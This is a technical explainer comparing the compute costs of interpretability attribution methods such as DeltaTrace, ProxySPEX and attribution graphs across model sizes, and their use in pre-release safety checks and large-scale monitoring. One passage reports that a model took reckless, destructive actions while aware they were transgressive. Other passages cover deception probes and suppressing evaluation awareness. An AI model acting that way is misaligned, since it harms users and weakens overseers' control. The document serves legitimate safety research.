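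The FlashTrace method explains many answer tokens at once. An attention head sends each answer token a copy of an input token's vector, multiplied by an attention weight. If three answer tokens attend to "Dallas" with weights of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3, the total contribution is 0.6 times the vector. FlashTrace therefore calculates the vector once, regardless of the answer's length. It then measures how much shorter the combined activation of the answer tokens would be without this contribution.

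FlashTrace traces an answer back through the model's reasoning in hops. The first hop scores all the text before the final answer. The second uses the scores of the reasoning tokens as weights and traces those tokens back to earlier text. Each hop takes about as much computation as a forward pass. Pan and colleagues report a speedup of more than 130 times over existing methods. By comparison, integrated gradients can take over ten hours for one 5,000-token answer.

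FlashTrace gives each input token a single non-negative score, so it can't identify words that made the answer less likely. Pan and colleagues also point out that it measures how much information reaches the answer, not a direct causal effect. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), a paper on models that reason about images, criticises FlashTrace's small number of hops, because evidence can pass through many reasoning steps before it reaches the answer. Its method adds up contributions over all paths.

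*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for hops by measuring how masking chosen prompt tokens changes the log-probability of the whole response. It runs the model on the original and masked prompts, keeping the response fixed, and divides the change among the masked tokens. This takes two forward passes and one modified backward pass. The reasoning tokens are the same in both runs, so none of the score can go to them.

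DeltaTrace's backward pass uses the average slope between the two runs instead of the slope at one of them. In the earlier example of saturated attention, where attribution patching missed almost all of the effect, the average slope gives the correct drop of 3.52. When two changes are multiplied together, DeltaTrace splits their joint effect equally, much as Shapley values do, so it also gives scores for single tokens but not for interactions.

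On Qwen3 8B, DeltaTrace took about as long as FlashTrace with one hop (11.4 seconds versus 12.2 for 16 examples) and used slightly less memory. When each method selected a tenth of the input tokens, DeltaTrace found 67% of the relevant ones for questions about two hidden facts, compared with 46% for FlashTrace. For questions about eight hidden facts, DeltaTrace found only 14% and FlashTrace 8%.

Attribution patching can also explain a whole answer with one backward pass from the answer's total log-probability. An attribution graph starts from individual next tokens, so at a minute per graph, explaining every token of a 5,000-token answer would take about three and a half days and produce 5,000 graphs to read. *CodeCircuit* reduces the number by building one graph per line of code. *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* adds up token scores within segments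 of a reasoning trace and reports that only a small fraction of the text contributes meaningfully to the answer, so a researcher could build graphs for only the segments that contribute.

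## How the costs grow with model size

A larger model always increases the compute per pass, but it increases the number of passes only for some methods. A longer prompt can increase both.

The number of masked inputs that SPEX and ProxySPEX need doesn't depend on the number of parameters, so an explanation takes about ten times as much compute for a model with ten times as many parameters. This assumes that larger models don't rely on many more strong interactions, which would require more bins. The assumption is unproven for frontier models, because the largest open model that Kang and colleagues tested has 3 billion parameters.

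Circuit methods that test parts of the model one at a time need more compute for larger models, both because each pass takes more compute and because there are more parts to test.

### One prompt on three models

The budget below compares models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters and a hypothetical model that uses a trillion parameters on every token. It rests on these assumptions:

- The prompt has 1,000 tokens, which the masking methods divide into 100 variables of about ten tokens each.
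- The models have 32, 80 and 128 layers, with widths of 4,096, 8,192 and 25,600.
- An H100 performs 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, as before. One forward pass then takes 0.03 seconds on the smallest model, 0.3 on the middle one and 4 on the largest.
- SPEX uses b = 8, ProxySPEX uses α = 8, and the attribution graph has 7,500 features and a transcoder that already exists.

Each cell gives the number of operations, with the total H100 time in brackets.

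| Method | Passes | 8 billion | 70 billion | 1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 3 | 4.8 × 10¹³ (0.1 s) | 4.2 × 10¹⁴ (0.8 s) | 6 × 10¹⁵ (12 s) |
| Attribution graph | about 375 | 6 × 10¹⁵ (12 s) | 5.3 × 10¹⁶ (2 min) | 7.5 × 10¹⁷ (25 min) |
| Attribution patching, then real patching of the top 1,000 | 1,003 | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ (32 s) | 1.4 × 10¹⁷ (5 min) | 2 × 10¹⁸ (1.1 h) |
| ProxySPEX | 5,315 | 8.5 × 10¹⁶ (3 min) | 7.4 × 10¹⁷ (25 min) | 1.1 × 10¹⁹ (6 h) |
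| SPEX | 31,488 | 5 × 10¹⁷ (17 min) | 4.4 × 10¹⁸ (2.4 h) | 6.3 × 10¹⁹ (35 h) |
| Real patching of every edge | 1.6 million, 40 million, 1 billion | 2.6 × 10¹⁹ (14 h) | 5.6 × 10²¹ (3,100 h) | 2 × 10²⁴ (1.1 million h) |
| Real patching of every neuron at every position | 460 million, 2.6 billion, 13 billion | 7.3 × 10²¹ (4,100 h) | 3.6 × 10²³ (200,000 h) | 2.6 × 10²⁵ (15 million h) |

The largest model has 125 times as many parameters as the smallest, and the compute in the first five rows grows by the same factor. Patching every neuron takes about 3,600 times as much compute, because the largest model also has 28 times as many neurons. Patching every edge takes about 78,000 times as much.

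The attribution graph avoids the second source of growth only because it is limited to 7,500 features. If more features are active in a larger model, the same limit leaves out more of the computation. Attribution patching scores every component in three passes regardless of model size, but on the largest model it returns 13 billion neuron scores for one prompt. Kramár and colleagues avoid most of the checking by verifying only the top-ranked components, and the third row shows that this remains feasible at a trillion parameters.

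Memory use also grows. At 16-bit precision, the parameters take up 16 GB, 140 GB and 2 TB, so the largest model needs more than 25 H100s with 80 GB each to run. Methods with a backward pass need roughly another 5, 26 and 130 GB to store the activations for the prompt. When a model is divided among many chips, they also spend time exchanging data, so the hours given for the largest model are probably too low.

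### Spreading out the training cost

An attribution graph appears to take little compute in the table because the budget leaves out training the transcoder. The hours below include that training and assume 163,840 features per layer and 3 billion training tokens. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that the Qwen3 transcoders released by Hanna and Ameisen have this width for every model size. The token count comes from the estimate by Ameisen and colleagues for Gemma 2 9B. The hours also include running the model once on those tokens to collect its activations.

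| | 8 billion | 70 billion | 1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-layer transcoders, H100-hours | 460 | 2,400 | 14,000 |
| Graphs that cost as much as this training | 140,000 | 82,000 | 34,000 |
| Cross-layer transcoder, H100-hours | 3,800 | 45,000 | 355,000 |
| Graphs that cost as much as this training | 1.1 million | 1.5 million | 850,000 |

For the 70-billion-parameter model, training single-layer transcoders takes as much compute as building 82,000 graphs. Including training, the graphs take less total compute than running ProxySPEX on the same prompts after about 6,200 prompts with single-layer transcoders, or 117,000 with a cross-layer one. The two methods are used to answer different questions, so this comparison only matters to someone who would be satisfied with either answer.

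On larger models, the computation spent on single-layer training is recovered after fewer graphs if the number of features per layer stays fixed, because the computation per graph then grows faster than the computation for training the transcoders. But a larger model may well need more features. Ameisen and colleagues increased the number of training steps almost in proportion to the number of features, so doubling the features nearly quadruples the training computation. Their largest run on Claude 3.5 Haiku used 30 million features and about 16 billion tokens. Training on that many tokens would multiply the transcoder part of the hours above by more than five.

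Collecting activations also creates a storage problem. Draye and colleagues needed 20 TB for 300 million tokens from a model with about a billion parameters. At the same rate, 3 billion tokens from the 70-billion-parameter model would take up about 4,000 TB before compression. Their library can compute the activations during training instead, but must then repeat the forward passes whenever it reuses a token.

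Several shortcuts could reduce the computation needed for cross-layer training. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) used code that skips inactive features, so the number of operations grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers rather than to its square. They also started from trained single-layer models, leaving out features that duplicated ones from earlier layers. Even so, they trained cross-layer transcoders only for the Gemma 3 models with 270 million and 1 billion parameters.

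Ameisen and colleagues suggest another shortcut, which they haven't tested. All features could share one linear transformation between each pair of layers instead of having their own decoder vectors for every later layer. For the 70-billion-parameter model in the table, this would cut the number of weights from about 4.5 trillion to 430 billion.

### Mixtures of experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, the number of operations in a forward pass depends on the parameters each token uses, while memory depends on all the parameters. For example, a model with a trillion parameters that uses 50 billion per token takes 0.2 seconds of H100 time for one pass over 1,000 tokens, less than the dense 70-billion-parameter model. ProxySPEX takes about 18 minutes on it, but the model needs 2 TB of memory.

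Masking suits mixture-of-experts models well. A program can process many masked inputs together, which gives every expert enough tokens to keep its chip busy. If masking a word sends a later token to a different expert, the output reflects that change.

Attribution patching relies on gradients, so it can miss the effect of a routing change in a mixture-of-experts model. Suppose a router scores expert A at 2.0 and expert B at 1.9, and only the higher-scoring expert runs. If patching an earlier component lowers A's score to 1.8, B runs instead and the output may change completely. The gradient describes only small changes around the original scores, where A still runs, so attribution patching does not capture B's effect on the output. It may then rank the component too low to be checked with real patching.

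A single transcoder can replace the router and all the experts in a layer, but its features then don't show which expert did the computation. The function it has to approximate is also more complicated than the number of active parameters suggests, so it may need more features than a transcoder for a dense model of the same speed. There is little evidence on how well this works. The package listing for *circuit-tracer*, the library by Hanna and colleagues, includes a cross-layer transcoder for GPT-OSS 20B, an open OpenAI model that uses about 3.6 billion of its 21 billion parameters on each token.

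### Access to outputs or to weights

SPEX and ProxySPEX need only a score for each masked input, so outsiders can apply them to some closed models. Kang and colleagues used SPEX to investigate GPT-4o mini's errors on the altered trolley problem without knowing the model's size, which OpenAI hasn't published. But they couldn't identify which components inside the model caused the errors.

The main obstacle is getting the score, which is usually based on the probability of the original answer. Some commercial interfaces return probabilities only for the tokens the model generates and a few alternatives, which is enough to score a one-word answer but not a fixed paragraph.

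If an interface returns only text, a researcher can estimate an answer's probability by sampling many answers and counting how often it occurs. With 100 answers per masked input, an estimate of a probability near 50% has a typical error of five percentage points. ProxySPEX would then take about 530,000 calls instead of 5,315. At an assumed price of one dollar per million input tokens, explaining one 1,000-token prompt would cost about $530 instead of $5, plus the price of the answers.

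Activation patching, attribution patching and attribution graphs require access to the model's weights and activations, so only the developer and those it gives access can use them on a closed model. Others can study an open model instead, but its circuits may differ from those of the closed model.

### The largest models so far

The table lists the largest model with a known size in the experiments described so far.

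| Method | Largest model |
|---|---|
| Exact extraction, around 13 variables | Qwen2.5 72B |
| SPEX | Llama 3.2 3B |
| ProxySPEX | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Attribution patching, checked by real patching | Pythia 12B |
| Edge Pruning | CodeLlama 13B |
| Attribution graphs with transcoders | Qwen3 14B |
| Attribution graphs of raw neurons | Qwen3 32B |

The method whose number of passes grows exponentially with the number of variables has been run on the largest model, because 13 variables need only 8,192 passes. The small model sizes listed for SPEX and ProxySPEX also reflect what the researchers chose to test more than a limit of the algorithms. Under the budget above, ProxySPEX would take 25 minutes on a 70-billion-parameter model. Coarse activation patching has also been used on a larger model than the table lists for it. In 2023, DeepMind researchers patched attention heads and MLP layers in Chinchilla,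 which has 70 billion parameters.

In 2026, Arora and colleagues rewrote their neuron-graph code to divide a model among several GPUs, which let them trace models with up to 32 billion parameters. The new version also combines backward passes and handles several prompts at once. With four H100s, it traced 10,000 addition prompts through Llama 3.1 8B in about six hours, or 8.6 GPU-seconds per prompt. The arithmetic alone would take much less time on such short prompts, but the method doesn't require training a transcoder first.

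Open transcoders are now available for somewhat larger models than those used in published transcoder experiments. McDougall and colleagues released single-layer transcoders for every layer of Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters. The widest set for the largest model has about 260,000 features in each of 62 layers, or 175 billion weights in total. A cross-layer transcoder with as many features would have about 2.8 trillion weights. *circuit-tracer* supports the Gemma 3 models only through an experimental part of the software, which Hanna and colleagues describe as slower and less memory-efficient.

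Graphs that also explain attention are available for much smaller models. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers them for Qwen3 1.7B. Sparse autoencoders are available for larger models, including one from Goodfire for Llama 3.3 70B, which Neuronpedia hosts. But a sparse autoencoder doesn't replace the MLPs, so it doesn't provide a complete attribution graph by itself.

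### Checks before release

In several system cards, the reports that accompany new models, Anthropic has described using interpretability before release. The *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) says the company "experimented with" attribution graphs and sparse autoencoder features as practical tools in its alignment assessment. Anthropic also used activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It applied these tools to specific behaviours, while automated behavioural audits covered thousands of transcripts.

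The same card reports that Anthropic repeated some of its behavioural audits while suppressing the model's internal representations of being evaluated. This takes little more computation than an ordinary audit because the suppression happens during the normal forward pass.

In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited set of partners, for defensive cybersecurity. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a web summary of the model's system card, the company trained a sparse autoencoder on one layer about two-thirds of the way through the model and used gradients to select the features that mattered for a behaviour. Features had labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "security bypass". The summary also describes automated flagging of training transcripts.

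For the 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier budget, training an autoencoder on one layer takes about 180 H100-hours, compared with 2,400 for transcoders of the same width on every layer. Most of the 180 hours goes to running the model to collect activations. Selecting features then takes only a few passes per transcript, but the result doesn't show how the model computed those features.

Interpretability also contributed to a headline finding in June 2026, when Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Anthropic's interpretability analyses indicated that the model was aware that the actions were transgressive, a claim the transcripts alone might not have supported. The cards suggest that looking inside the model has become a regular part of Anthropic's assessments. From their descriptions, Anthropic seems to use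 attribution graphs for case studies of selected behaviours rather than as a routine check on every transcript.

One reason is that sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs take work to interpret. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (May 2026) acknowledged that they "don't speak for themselves" and introduced a method that turns activations directly into text.

The other two laboratories' public work is further from a release check. *Gemma Scope 2* gives outside researchers tools for studying Google DeepMind's open models. OpenAI worked with Neuronpedia to publish circuits from a model trained to write Python code. Most of that model's weights are zero, which makes its circuits easier to read but requires training a special model. Neither project shows whether the companies use circuits in internal tests of their products.

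### A million prompts

A developer may want to check a million conversations rather than explain one. The table gives the cost for a million 1,000-token prompts on the 70-billion-parameter model.

| Method | H100-hours |
|---|---|
| One forward pass per prompt | 78 |
| Attribution patching | 230 |
| Attribution graphs, without training | 29,000 |
| ProxySPEX | 410,000 |
| SPEX | 2.4 million |

With a thousand H100s, ProxySPEX would take about 17 days, or about eight months on the trillion-parameter model. Even at the speed Arora and colleagues reached on the much smaller Llama model, a million neuron graphs would take 2,400 GPU-hours.

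A filter that takes little compute can select which prompts to analyze in more detail. One option is a probe, which measures how strongly the activations point in a direction associated with, for example, deception. For one layer of the 70-billion-parameter model, this takes about 16,000 operations per token, less than a millionth of the forward pass. Another option is to check all 163,840 features of a sparse autoencoder, which adds about 2% to the compute of the forward pass. If the model has to process the conversations anyway, the developer can run either filter at the same time and avoid the 78 hours as well.

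Outsiders can filter prompts by masking parts of them and checking how the answer changes. Removing each of ten paragraphs in turn takes 11 passes per prompt, or about 860 hours for a million prompts, and identifies answers that depend heavily on one passage. Like other tests that remove one part at a time, it misses cases where the answer depends on a fact that appears in more than one paragraph. Probes don't work as a filter unless someone knows what to look for before training them.

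Suppose 1,000 of the million prompts show a problem, and a probe flags 90% of those and 1% of the others. It flags 10,890 prompts, and running ProxySPEX on all of them takes about 4,500 hours, roughly 1% of the time needed to explain all million. Running it on only 100 of the flagged prompts takes 41 hours. A person would need 200 hours to read attribution graphs for the same 100 prompts, at two hours per graph.

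The probe has also missed 100 problem prompts among the roughly 989,000 it didn't flag. The developer can estimate how many it missed by explaining a random sample of the unflagged prompts with the slower method, if the explanations would reveal the problem. Checking 300 prompts takes about 120 hours, and finding no problem prompts among them shows with 95% confidence only that the rate is below 1%, which allows for almost 10,000 missed prompts. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% requires checking about 30,000 prompts and finding no problem prompts, which takes 12,400 hours, nearly three times as long as explaining every prompt the probe flagged.
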